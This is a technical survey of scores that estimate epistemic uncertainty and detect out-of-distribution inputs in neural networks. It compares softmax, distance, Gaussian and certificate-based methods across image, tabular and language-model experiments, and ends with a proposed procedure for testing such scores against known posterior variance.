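The improvement on scaled noise is very large in three of the four cases, while the gains on ordinary images are small. This fits the theory, which covers only inputs very far from the data. The noise test also favours the method, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance partly by making the network uncertain on unscaled noise.

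The exception is MNIST, where the average confidence on scaled noise stayed at 99.9%. The theorem covers only two classes, and even then the limit can be close to 1. A Laplace approximation over all layers raised the AUROC on MNIST against scaled noise to 0.973, but it took 151 seconds to make predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version and 1.2 for the ordinary network.

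### Covariance estimated from other data

All of these scores need the training data or a summary of it. Developers of large language models usually don't release theirs, so outside researchers have to estimate the covariance from other text. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) show in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* that this can distort the result.

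They start from a formula that extends the regression variance to all the weights of a network. If g is the gradient of a predicted probability with respect to the weights, the variance of that probability is approximately

gᵀ Cov[θ] g,

where θ stands for the weights. For the output of a linear model, the gradient is φ and the formula reduces to φᵀA⁻¹φ. Their experiments therefore concern the covariance of the weights, which is not the same as the covariance of the features, although in a linear model the second largely determines the first.

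Suppose a researcher has the classifier from the running example but only the three class B training examples, and computes the regression variance from those. The variance at −3, a point the classifier trained on, rises from 0.453 to 3.625. The variance at 6, far outside the training data, is also 3.625, so the score no longer separates the two points.

Grünefeld and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model. They trained DistilBERT, a small model, to classify posts from 20 internet newsgroups, then estimated the covariance from only one of four groups of topics each time. For each estimate, they divided the average uncertainty on each group by the value obtained with the full training set, and scaled the four ratios to average 1. With the covariance from computing posts, the ratio was 0.28 on computing posts and 1.88 on posts from the discussion groups. With the covariance from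 the discussion groups, it was 1.88 on computing posts and 0.32 on discussion posts. The differences came entirely from the data used to estimate the covariance, because the model was the same each time and had trained on all the topics.

Adding more topics reduced the distortion on average, but not reliably. One combination of three groups was almost as uneven as the worst single group. Without the training data, a researcher can't tell which combinations are safe.

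Replacing the covariance with the identity matrix reduces the score to the squared length of the gradient, ‖g‖². In the newsgroup experiment, ranking inputs by ‖g‖² came closer to the full-covariance ranking (a rank correlation of 0.979) than using any single-topic covariance estimate did (0.920 to 0.962). On small classification problems where the posterior could be sampled, the rank correlation between ‖g‖² and the posterior variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, and using the estimated covariance barely improved it. In a nonlinear regression problem, however, using the covariance raised the correlation from 0.81 to 0.97.

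The identity matrix favours no part of the data because it doesn't use the data. The score then depends on the training set only through the trained weights, so unlike the regression variance, it can't reflect how many examples there are. It also behaves more like a softmax score than a distance. In the running example with an intercept, the gradient of class B's probability is p(1 − p)·(1, h). Its squared length is 0.0625 at h = 0, 0.00006 at h = 3 and about 10⁻⁹ at h = 6, because p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than h grows.

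For large language models, the practical benefit has been limited so far. Grünefeld and colleagues used ‖g‖² to predict whether four models' answers were correct. Its average AUROC was 0.52 on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and 0.55 on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Combining ‖g‖² with an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty raised these values to 0.61 and 0.63, but the aleatoric estimate alone reached 0.60 on both.

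## The scores compared as detectors

In the six-example data set, the last-layer distance and the per-class Gaussian separated the empty points from the training examples, while the largest softmax score and the functional margin did no better than chance. Some experiments on image networks have produced the opposite ranking.

### Five classes against five

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz tested all four scores in their experiment comparing the functional and geometrical margins. They trained two kinds of network, a variant of ResNet-18 and a VGG, on five of ten classes chosen at random and held out the other five. Detecting held-out classes is harder than detecting images from a second data set, because the held-out images come from the same source as the training images and differ only in what they show.

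| Score | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | SVHN | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax score | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Functional margin | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Last-layer distance | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian covariance (regression variance) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Orthonormal certificates | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
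| Dropout ensemble | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Oracle | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The two softmax scores beat the last-layer distance and the Gaussian covariance on every data set, by almost 0.2 on average. The dropout ensemble switches off random units during prediction and measures how much the resulting predictions differ. Unlike the other methods, it requires training the whole network from scratch.

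The oracle is a classifier trained on examples of both groups, so it is not a usable detector, but it uses the same last-layer features as the other single-network scores. On CIFAR-10 it reached 0.94, so those features still held most of the information needed to recognize the held-out classes. Feature collapse therefore can't explain why the distance reached only 0.60. The distance was a poor measure of how the two groups' features differed.

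Part of the reason may be that Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz reported each score's average over several settings, because a designer has no OOD examples to tune a detector on. For the distance, the settings were the 0th, 1st, 10th and 50th percentiles. If these refer to an input's distances to all training examples, the 0th percentile is the nearest distance and the 50th is the median. With five classes of similar size, the half of the training examples nearest to an input must include examples from other classes.

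In the running example, the median distance is 2 at the empty point 0 and at the training examples at 1 and 2, and it is 3 at the training example at 3. Its AUROC is 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the second-nearest distance. In the image experiments, the distance had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.13 across settings, while the softmax scores had at most 0.02. The low averages therefore do not show how well the nearest distance would have done by itself.

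### Orthonormal certificates

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz base their method on a thought experiment. Suppose we train a classifier to output 0 on the training distribution and 1 on some other distribution. Changing the other distribution would change the classifier, but it would still output 0 on the training data. A large collection of functions that are 0 on the training data, and otherwise as varied as possible, should therefore contain some that are far from 0 on any unfamiliar input.

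Each of these functions is called a certificate. In the simplest version, the certificates are the columns of a matrix C, and training minimizes

(1/n) Σ ℓ(Cᵀφ(x_i), 0) + λ‖CᵀC − I‖,

where φ(x_i) is the feature vector of training example i and ℓ is a loss that penalizes outputs other than 0. The second term pushes the columns to have length 1 and to be at right angles to each other. Without it, C = 0 would be a perfect solution and would detect nothing. The uncertainty score of a new input is ‖Cᵀφ(x)‖².

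If ℓ is the squared error, the best certificates are the directions in which the training features vary least. This makes the method a relative of the global Mahalanobis distance, which can be written as

D² = Σ_j (v_j · (h − μ))² / λ_j,

where the v_j are the principal directions of the training features and λ_j is the variance along each. Dividing by λ_j gives the most weight to directions with little variance. Certificates keep only those directions and weight them equally.

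Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz also derived bounds for Gaussian features and concluded from them that certificates can separate two distributions only if the directions with almost no variation differ enough between them. The running example illustrates this limit if each training example also has a second feature close to 0. A single certificate then outputs that second feature. The input (3, 50) gets a score of 2,500, but the inputs (0, 0) and (6, 0) both get 0, because they differ from the training data only along the direction in which the training data vary.

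On the image data sets, the certificates had the best average of the single-network methods, ahead of softmax entropy at 0.87. A certificate detector on an MNIST network rejected 96% of Fashion-MNIST images, compared with 85% for the next best method. Without the orthonormality term, the AUROC fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, about level with the softmax scores.

In the same experiment, a detector based on principal component analysis reached only 0.55 to 0.64, even though it finds the same kind of directions. This result doesn't fit the simple explanation. The loss may matter, because Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz recommend training certificates with the loss of the original task, which for a classifier is not the squared error.

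Later tests of certificates were much less favourable. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, trained 32 certificates with squared error and repeated the held-out-class test. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.454 with a small convolutional network and 0.523 with a more accurate one, compared with 0.83 originally. On MNIST, it was 0.866, compared with 0.95 originally.

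The AUROC also depends on the number of certificates. On the MNIST network, which has 128 last-layer features, raising the number from 32 to 128 lowered the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.139. With as many certificates as features, C is a square matrix with orthonormal columns, which preserves lengths, so the score is the squared length of the feature vector. Unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors, so they are scored as more familiar than images from the training classes.

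To remove the effect of length, Gillis and colleagues divide by it:

‖Cᵀφ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖.

The new score is the sine of the angle between the features and the subspace in which the certificates are 0. Suppose a familiar input has features (3, 0.3) and an unfamiliar one has (0.2, 0.2). The certificate's output is larger for the familiar input (0.3 versus 0.2), but the new score is smaller (0.10 versus 0.71). On four networks, the new score raised the AUROC for near OOD images by 0.16 to 0.18. For far OOD images, it helped on three networks but lowered the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.300 on the fourth, where the useful information was in the length of the features, which the new score ignores.

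### 266 classes of ImageNet

Ten-class data sets are small, so Belghazi and Lopez-Paz repeated the exercise on ImageNet in a benchmark called UIMNET. They used a pretrained network to compute the average features of each of the 1,000 classes, then grouped these averages into a tree by similarity. They used 266 classes from one side of the tree's first split for training and 266 from the other side as OOD inputs. The training classes are mostly man-made objects and the OOD classes are all animals, so the two groups differ a great deal in content, though all the photographs come from ImageNet.

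The table gives results for single networks with ordinary training. The columns on flagged images use a threshold that flags 5% of in-distribution validation images.

| Score | AUROC, ResNet-18 | AUROC, ResNet-50 | OOD images flagged, ResNet-18 | OOD images flagged, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax score | 0.795 | 0.846 | 24.5% | 33.6% |
| Functional margin | 0.775 | 0.822 | 17.7% | 22.3% |
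| Softmax entropy | 0.811 | 0.869 | 25.8% | 38.2% |

The AUROC values are similar to those on the small data sets, but at this threshold even the best score misses more than 60% of the animals. ResNet-50 did better than the smaller ResNet-18 on every measure. Averaging five networks raised the AUROC of the largest softmax score by only 0.024 for ResNet-18 and 0.010 for ResNet-50.

The margin came last here, although it had been slightly ahead of the largest score in the five-class experiment. The number of classes may explain this, because a network with 266 classes can spread its probability in many more ways than one with five. Suppose a familiar image is ambiguous between two similar tools, with scores of 0.5 each, and an unfamiliar image gets 0.5 for one class and 0.05 for each of ten others. The largest score is the same for both. The margin is 0 for the familiar image and 0.45 for the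 unfamiliar one, so it wrongly ranks the familiar image as the more uncertain of the two. The entropy ranks them correctly, at 1 bit for the familiar image and 2.66 bits for the unfamiliar one.

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz published no figures for the per-class Gaussians. They wrote that they could not get competitive results from them, and suggested that 266 classes make density estimation hard. Too little data per class is another likely cause. They fitted the Gaussians to a validation set containing a tenth of the ImageNet training images, or at most about 130 images per class, which is far fewer than the 512 last-layer features of a ResNet-18 or the 2,048 of a ResNet-50. DDU had the same problem with small subsets of Dirty-MNIST. The failure is therefore weak evidence against Gaussian scores fitted to enough data.

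The certificates did even worse. For single networks, their AUROC was exactly 0.500 in every configuration and they flagged no images, as would happen with a constant output. In this version the certificates were a small network of several layers, and the default strength of the orthonormality term was 0. Model selection could not correct a bad setting, because it used the classifier's likelihood on in-distribution images, which the certificates do not affect. The result is probably due more to the implementation than to the idea, but it shows that the method is easy to get wrong without OOD examples to check it on.

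UIMNET also tested spectral normalization, the constraint that SNGP uses to preserve distances, and found no significant improvement in OOD detection. With a ResNet-50, the AUROC of the largest softmax score fell from 0.846 to 0.837. UIMNET did not test the nearest-neighbour distance, which spectral normalization might still improve.

### Which inputs each score detects

Two scores can fail on different inputs, which an average AUROC doesn't show. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* using two-dimensional data. The training data form two half-moon-shaped classes, and the OOD points form three clusters, A, B and C. Cluster A lies far from all the training data, and cluster C lies where the nearest training examples come from both classes. They applied four scores to a trained classifier, three of them computed from its last-layer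 features.

| Score | OOD points detected |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from all training features together | cluster A only |
| Reconstruction error within each class | clusters A and B |
| Largest softmax score | points on or near the decision boundary |
| Disagreement among the labels of the nearest neighbours | cluster C only |

The reconstruction error is the part of an input's features that remains after removing a class's main directions of variation. The neighbour score in this experiment measures whether nearby points have different labels, so it differs from the last-layer distance. It behaves like a softmax score, because it is high between the classes and low far away on either side.

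The pattern matches the running example, where the softmax scores flag the gap at 0 but miss the point 6, and the global Gaussian flags 6 but misses the gap. A detector that flags an input when either score is high would find both. Kaur and colleagues built such combinations for the half-moons, with thresholds that accept 95% of in-distribution points. The softmax score and the global Mahalanobis distance together detected 62.7% of the OOD points, the reconstruction error and the neighbour labels detected 95.9%, and all four scores detected 99.5%.

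Combining scores also helped on images. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as OOD images, the AUROC was 0.899 for the largest softmax score, 0.939 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.969 for a combination of four scores. The combination's weights came from a small sample that included OOD images, which gave it an advantage. Kaur and colleagues report similar performance with artificially altered training images in place of the OOD images.

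### Nearest neighbours in the lead

The last-layer distance ranks first in more recent results. Gillis and colleagues ran several detectors on a single ResNet-18 that was trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and reached 94.0% accuracy. The near OOD images came from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The far OOD images were handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs of textures.

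| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax score | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Distance to the 50th-nearest neighbour, scaled features | 0.887 | 0.934 |
| Per-class Mahalanobis distance, shared covariance | 0.820 | 0.920 |
| Certificates, original score | 0.680 | 0.790 |
| Certificates, divided by length | 0.807 | 0.906 |
| Disagreement among 32 final layers | 0.858 | 0.912 |

The last row is the main method Gillis and colleagues propose. It trains 32 small classifiers on the same frozen features, with a penalty that keeps their internal activations from becoming too similar, and uses their disagreement as the score. It finished behind the neighbour distance, which makes the ranking more credible, since Gillis and colleagues had no stake in promoting the distance. All the detectors used standard settings without tuning on the OOD images. However, the first three rows come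 from a single trained network, so they don't show how much the differences of 0.01 to 0.07 would vary with another training run.

The Mahalanobis distance detected far images better than the softmax score did, but near images worse. The neighbour distance did best on both, but it requires storing the features of all 50,000 training images. With 512 features each, that is 25.6 million numbers, more than twice the number of weights in the network.

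### Why the order changed

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the largest softmax score rose from 0.78 in the five-class experiment to 0.859 on the near images in 2026. The AUROC of the last-layer distance rose from 0.60 to 0.887, and that of the Gaussian score from 0.64 to 0.820. The two feature-based scores improved much more than the softmax score, but several things changed at once between the two experiments.

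Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz computed the last-layer distance from raw features and averaged over four percentiles. The 2026 version scales every feature vector to length 1 and uses the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour, as Sun and colleagues do. The two Gaussian scores measure different quantities. The earlier one is the regression variance, which can be lowest in the gap between classes, and the later one is the per-class distance.

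According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, early work found the Mahalanobis distance unstable on ImageNet, and later work resolved much of the problem by normalizing the features. In their own experiments with convolutional networks, keeping only the main directions of variation in the training features improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons.

The five-class experiment tested on held-out classes from the same data set, while the 2026 comparison tested on other data sets. Images from another data set can differ in cropping, resolution or colour as well as content, and feature distances can reflect these differences even if the classifier's decision does not depend on them. That would favour the distance score in the later test. The networks' tasks also differed, since separating five classes takes fewer distinctions than separating ten.

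**The network.** Gillis and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.623 for the largest softmax score on held-out CIFAR-10 classes, using a small convolutional network with 81% accuracy. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz reported 0.78 for the same kind of test with larger networks. On MNIST, where even small networks are almost perfectly accurate, the two results are close, at 0.908 and 0.89 respectively.

The results of Kaur and colleagues isolate the effect of the network better, because the data and the scores stay the same. All three networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10, and the Mahalanobis distance is the per-class version.

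| Network | Scenes (LSUN), softmax | Scenes (LSUN), Mahalanobis | ImageNet, softmax | ImageNet, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.910 | 0.965 | 0.910 | 0.950 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.928 | 0.871 | 0.908 | 0.843 |
| DenseNet | 0.921 | 0.912 | 0.893 | 0.903 |

The softmax score's performance hardly depends on the network here. The Mahalanobis distance does clearly better than the softmax score with the ResNet-34 and clearly worse with the ResNet-50, although the two networks belong to the same family. Which score ranks higher can therefore depend on the network used for the comparison.

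Training also affects detection, even when the architecture stays the same. Gillis and colleagues compared an ordinary network with three copies trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. On house numbers, the AUROC of the certificates fell from 0.839 to between 0.509 and 0.622, and the AUROC of the neighbour distance also fell.

### Choosing a score from the features

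Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested directly whether the features determine which score works best. They compared 20 scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on four data sets, and used a separate image model to sort the OOD sets into near, middle and far. They used a measure based on how many errors a system makes at each level of acceptance, rather than the AUROC, and counted both misclassified familiar images and accepted OOD images as errors. For OOD detection, they left out familiar images that the network misclassified, so that flagging them would not improve a score's result.

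With convolutional networks, the maximum logit and the related energy score were best at detecting near OOD images. Scores that compare features with class means, decision boundaries or nearest neighbours were best on far images. One of these, NNGuide, combines a neighbour similarity with the classifier's own confidence. The plain neighbour distance was not among the 20 scores. With vision transformers, no single group led on near images, and scores based on reconstruction errors or similar residuals led on most of the others.

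They relate this to neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the weight vectors of the final layer line up with the means. Scores that compare an input with class means or decision boundaries do well when this pattern is strong, while scores based on gradients or on the shape of the feature distribution do better when it is weak. Networks with similar collapse measurements had similar rankings of scores, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.68.

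To test whether the relationship is useful in practice, they used measurements from one family of convolutional networks (VGG-13) to learn which scores tend to be competitive. They then predicted shortlists of scores for another family, ResNet-18, without using any OOD images for it. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best available score was 51% smaller on near images, 67% smaller on middle ones and 84% smaller on far ones than the gap for the strongest fixed score. However, the shortlists usually contained four to six scores, and the comparison used whichever turned out best, while someone without OOD images would still have to pick one.

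## Testing scores where the true uncertainty is known

Detection benchmarks rank scores by how well they separate in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs, and the ranking changes with the network and the OOD images. They can't show whether a score matches the epistemic uncertainty at a single input, because nobody knows how uncertain the label of a photograph should be. With synthetic data, the researcher chooses the process that produces the labels, so the correct epistemic uncertainty at every input follows from the rules of probability.

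### How the answer can be known

The construction has three steps.

1. Choose a prior over functions and draw one function from it. This is the true function.
2. Choose training inputs, compute the function's value at each, and add noise of known variance.
3. Condition the same prior on these training data. The variance of the resulting posterior at an input is the epistemic uncertainty there.

The posterior is correct because the prior in step 3 is the one that produced the function in step 1. To a learner who has only the training data, the true function is one more draw from the posterior. This can also be used to check the computation, because the true value should fall inside the posterior's central 90% interval 90% of the time.

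If the prior is a Gaussian process, the posterior variance has an exact formula. Let k(x, x′) be the prior covariance between the function's values at x and x′, K the matrix of these covariances among the training inputs, k_x the vector of covariances between x and the training inputs, and Σ the diagonal matrix of noise variances. The variance at x is

k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + Σ)⁻¹ k_x.

The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is the amount that the data remove.

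### Four priors for the same six examples

The table shows the results of this method for the six training examples under four priors. The straight-line prior is the Bayesian linear model that gives the regression variance, with noise variance 1. The other three are Gaussian processes with noise variance 0.01 and covariance exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is the length scale.

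| Query feature h | Straight line | ℓ = 0.5 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.963 | 0.014 | 0.0054 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.0099 | 0.0078 | 0.0049 |
| 3 | 0.453 | 0.0099 | 0.0091 | 0.0077 |
| 6 | 1.384 | 1.000 | 0.764 | 0.227 |

Because the noise differs, only the order within each column is comparable. (With noise variance 0.01, the straight line gives 0.0017 at 0 and 0.0049 at 3, which is the same order.)

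With ℓ = 0.5, function values one unit apart have a correlation of only 0.14, so the examples at −1 and 1 remove less than 4% of the variance at 0. With ℓ = 4, the correlation is 0.97 and the function bends slowly. The variance is then lower at 0 than at 3, as with the straight line, because 0 has examples on both sides, while 3 has them only at 3 itself and to its left.

A high score at a training point therefore counts as an error only under an assumed class of functions. The regression variance is exactly right if a straight line produced the data, and badly wrong if the function can change within half a unit. All four priors make 6 the most uncertain of the four points, but another prior, which allows only rules with a single cut, leaves no doubt about the label at 6.

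Spearman's rank correlation measures how well a score's order agrees with the correct order. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are reversed. The next table gives it for the four query points, where low softmax scores and small margins count as high uncertainty.

| Score | Straight line | ℓ = 0.5 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax score, functional margin | −1.00 | −0.32 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
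| Last-layer distance, per-class Gaussian distance | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Regression variance, global Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Four points are too few to rank the scores in general, but they show that the best score can change with the prior even when the data, features and classifier stay the same. The softmax scores correlate negatively with the true uncertainty under all four priors, mostly because they assign the lowest uncertainty to the point 6.

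### A benchmark of 312 tasks

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) apply the same construction on a much larger scale. They kept the inputs of 13 real tabular data sets, with 4 to 21 variables each, and replaced the original labels with numerical ones generated from three priors: Gaussian processes, sums of 200 regression trees, and small Bayesian neural networks. The trees produce functions with abrupt jumps, and the networks produce smooth ones.

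They combined these priors with four patterns of noise and two kinds of coverage to make 312 tasks, and repeated each task ten times. To control coverage, they sorted the inputs of each data set into five shells by Mahalanobis distance from the mean. Balanced training sets draw equally from all five shells. The other training sets are the same size but include no examples from the outermost shell, so about a fifth of the test inputs require extrapolation.

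Their main target is the posterior excess risk, which is a method's regret under squared error, averaged over all functions that remain plausible. It has two parts:

posterior variance + (prediction − posterior mean)².

Suppose that at one input the posterior variance is 0.04 and the prediction is 0.5 away from the posterior mean. The excess risk, or expected avoidable error, is 0.04 + 0.5² = 0.29. At another input the variance is 0.20 and the prediction equals the posterior mean, so the excess risk is 0.20. A perfect estimate of the posterior variance would rank the second input as more uncertain, although the excess risk is larger at the first.

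Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods, including Bayesian linear regression, Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and several kinds of neural network. Their average rank correlations with the posterior excess risk ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. A Gaussian process that models both the function and its noise and a version of SNGP that also estimates the noise had the highest correlations. Evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs the parameters of a distribution over predictions, was one of the two worst methods. Every method agreed better with the posterior variance than with the excess risk, so the usual estimates leave out errors in the prediction itself.

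The choice of prior affected the ranking less than the running example might suggest. Kendall's W, which is 1 when several rankings are identical and 0 when they do not agree at all, was 0.81 across the three priors, and the same methods came first and last under every prior. Methods did gain from a matching prior. For example, tree ensembles had an average rank of 9.0 when trees had generated the data and 12.8 otherwise.

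The benchmark also provides evidence on whether preserving distance improves uncertainty estimates, which the image experiments with SNGP and DUQ left open. Wizgall and colleagues retrained eight neural methods with spectral normalization and, as a control, with strong weight decay, which limits the size of the weights. For the four methods that compute uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalization raised the correlation with excess risk by 0.10 to 0.11, and weight decay raised it by at most about half as much. In a statistical analysis, better preservation of distances between nearby inputs explained the improvement for two of these four methods but not for the other two. Ensembles did not benefit from spectral normalization. These results are more direct evidence than an improvement in OOD detection, but they come from tabular data, where distance between inputs is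 more meaningful than pixel distance between images.

### Red and white wine

In one experiment in the benchmark, Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on 11 chemical measurements of white wines, again with synthetic labels, and used red wines as OOD inputs. For comparison, they also computed two distance scores of the kind discussed above: the Mahalanobis distance to the training data and the average distance to the ten nearest training examples. Both used the 11 measurements instead of last-layer features.

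Red wines are far from white wines on average, so distance alone separates them almost perfectly. To remove this difference in distance, Wizgall and colleagues sorted all the test wines into 20 bins by Mahalanobis distance and kept equal numbers of red and white wines in each bin, which left about 134 of each colour.

| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched on distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
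| Average distance to ten nearest neighbours | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.979 | 0.485 |
| Gaussian process with modelled noise | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP with modelled noise | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The matched red wines still have unusual combinations of measurements, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity. Under the Gaussian process prior, their true posterior variance was 1.36 times that of the matched white wines. The two distance scores and the top two methods in the main ranking missed most of this difference.

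The deep ensemble was the best at detecting the matched red wines, but two other methods estimated uncertainty better. With distance held constant, the ensemble's rank correlation with the true posterior variance was 0.37, compared with 0.90 for the Gaussian process with modelled noise and 0.76 for SNGP. Those two methods tracked how uncertainty varied among white wines but did not capture its rise on red ones.

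The true posterior variance is a poor out-of-distribution detector here. Under the Gaussian process prior, its AUROC on the matched wines was 0.643, and the ensemble's was 0.645. A score with an AUROC of 0.9 would have been a better detector but a worse measure of epistemic uncertainty, as the classifier trained on both colours shows.

On all the wines, the ranking by AUROC agreed closely with the benchmark's ranking by posterior excess risk (Kendall's W = 0.89). After matching, W fell to 0.64, where 0.5 means no association between two rankings. OOD detection performance therefore predicted the quality of the uncertainty estimates when the OOD inputs were far away, but hardly at all when they were not. The experiment covers only one pair of data sets and a small matched sample, so the exact numbers may not generalize, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a high AUROC does not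 guarantee a good uncertainty estimate.

### Errors hidden by agreement

The gap between a prediction and the posterior mean can be large even where a model has plenty of data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) demonstrate this in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* with labels from

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise,

where x lies between 0 and 1 and the noise variance is x⁴. Between 0 and 0.4 the function passes through more than seven full cycles with almost no noise. Above 0.4 it declines smoothly, but the noise is strong. Epistemic uncertainty should be high on the left and low on the right.

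A deep ensemble produced misleading estimates on the left. Regularization kept its networks from fitting the rapid cycles, so they all made similar errors. Their predictions therefore differed little, which made the epistemic estimate small. The errors raised the aleatoric estimate instead, because a network that estimates noise from its own errors learns the noise variance plus the squared error of its prediction. At x = 0.2, the noise variance is 0.0016. If every network's prediction there is 0.5 too low, the ensemble's aleatoric variance is about 0.25 and its epistemic variance is about 0.

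The members of an ensemble share one training set, so their disagreement also doesn't measure how the predictions would change with a different sample of data. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty cannot be fully estimated, even in principle, because finding the bias requires knowing the true function.

A distance or covariance score would miss this error too, because there are training inputs throughout the difficult region. This is a failure if the score is meant to predict avoidable error, which includes the bias, but not if it is meant to estimate the posterior variance, which doesn't.

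### Classes with known probabilities

The benchmark and the sine example both predict numbers. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested classifiers on two-dimensional data with known class probabilities. The points of both classes surround the origin, and one class spreads further out. In one of their data sets, the probability of the wider class at distance r from the origin is

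1 / (1 + 8 exp(−r/4)).

Six methods were trained on 250 to 10,000 points. On test points from the same distribution, the average uncertainty fell or stayed constant as the training set grew, except with evidential deep learning, where it rose. Far from the data, networks with ReLU units gave near-certain predictions and an uncertainty close to zero, even in an ensemble. A Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty there.

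The networks' predictions in the tail of this data set were almost exactly right, although this result looks like a clear failure. At r = 80, where the nearer of two OOD test sets begins, the formula gives the wider class a probability within 0.00000002 of 1. However, a correct prediction does not show that the training data justify the confidence, as at the point 6 in the running example.

A second experiment removed the lucky agreement by giving both classes the same distribution, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the ensemble's predictions varied widely with direction and training settings. The evidential network gave probabilities of 0.5 when suitably tuned, but its uncertainty stayed close to zero. The Gaussian process also failed, because its software fitted the prior variance to the data. Since the labels had no pattern, the fitted variance shrank towards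 zero, and so did the uncertainty. Only a method that estimates the joint density of inputs and labels remained uncertain far from the data. A Gaussian process is therefore a reliable reference only if its prior is fixed in advance or fitted carefully. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond their three data sets.

A centroid score, which measures the distance to the class centres as DUQ does, can be high where the predictor makes little error. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) computes this score for two overlapping Gaussian classes. The score was high in all four corners of the plot, far from both centres, but the expected error was not high in all of them. The running example has the same pattern if the true rule is a single cut. The per-class distance is highest at 6, where the classifier is right, and a quarter as large at 0, where the label is unknown.

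This comparison penalizes the centroid score for a task it wasn't designed for. The score is a single number, whereas Hoarau's test requires a set of predictions for each input, so Hoarau drew artificial predictions with the score as their variance. The test itself, called epistemic calibration, also has a limit. It takes all inputs with the same set of predictions h and requires the variance of h to equal their average squared distance from the true frequency p of class 1. But that average is

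Var(h) + (mean of h − p)²,

so the variance cancels and the condition is simply that the mean of h equals p. If p = 0.5, the predictions 0.4 and 0.6 satisfy it, and so do the predictions 0 and 1. Passing the test doesn't show that the amount of uncertainty is right.

### Adding data in one place

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) measured epistemic uncertainty while varying the amount of training data from one region. They trained a robot arm to insert a USB connector, and a separate network to predict whether an action would lead to a failure such as excessive force. The network also outputs an epistemic uncertainty, and a recovery policy takes over if either value is too high. Shithil and Liu collected 200 trajectories from a region where failures occur, trained the network on 10%, 50% and 100% of them, and evaluated it on the same 50 held-out trajectories each time. The average uncertainty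 fell with each increase in training data.

The design is good because the test inputs and the region stay the same. The nearest-neighbour distance would also fall in such a test, whereas a softmax score could move either way. But the true uncertainty is unknown for a physical robot, so the experiment can't show whether the fall was large enough. It also has no second region where the amount of data stayed constant, so the same result would occur if the network became more confident everywhere.

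The network's epistemic estimate calls for some caution because it comes from a regression form of evidential deep learning, which divides the aleatoric estimate by a learned amount of evidence. In the benchmark of Wizgall and colleagues, a tree method that uses the same formula gave epistemic and aleatoric estimates with a rank correlation of 1.00, so dividing by the evidence did not noticeably change the order. The uncertainty was still useful in the robot experiments, where adding it to the predicted risk as a trigger for recovery reduced unsafe events by 53% on the USB task.

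### A test procedure

These studies suggest a sequence of tests for any score proposed as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The numerical examples use the Gaussian process with length scale ℓ = 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

1. State the target. Posterior variance, posterior excess risk and error relative to one fixed function can rank the same inputs differently. The last of these is zero wherever a prediction happens to be right, even if there are no data nearby.

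2. Find where the score is highest and lowest. Plot it along a line through the training data, a gap and an empty region outside, next to the true posterior variance. This takes minutes and reveals errors that an average hides, such as the low regression variance at 0.

3. Compute the rank correlation with the target over inputs with many different amounts of nearby data, since the AUROC depends little on the order within each group.

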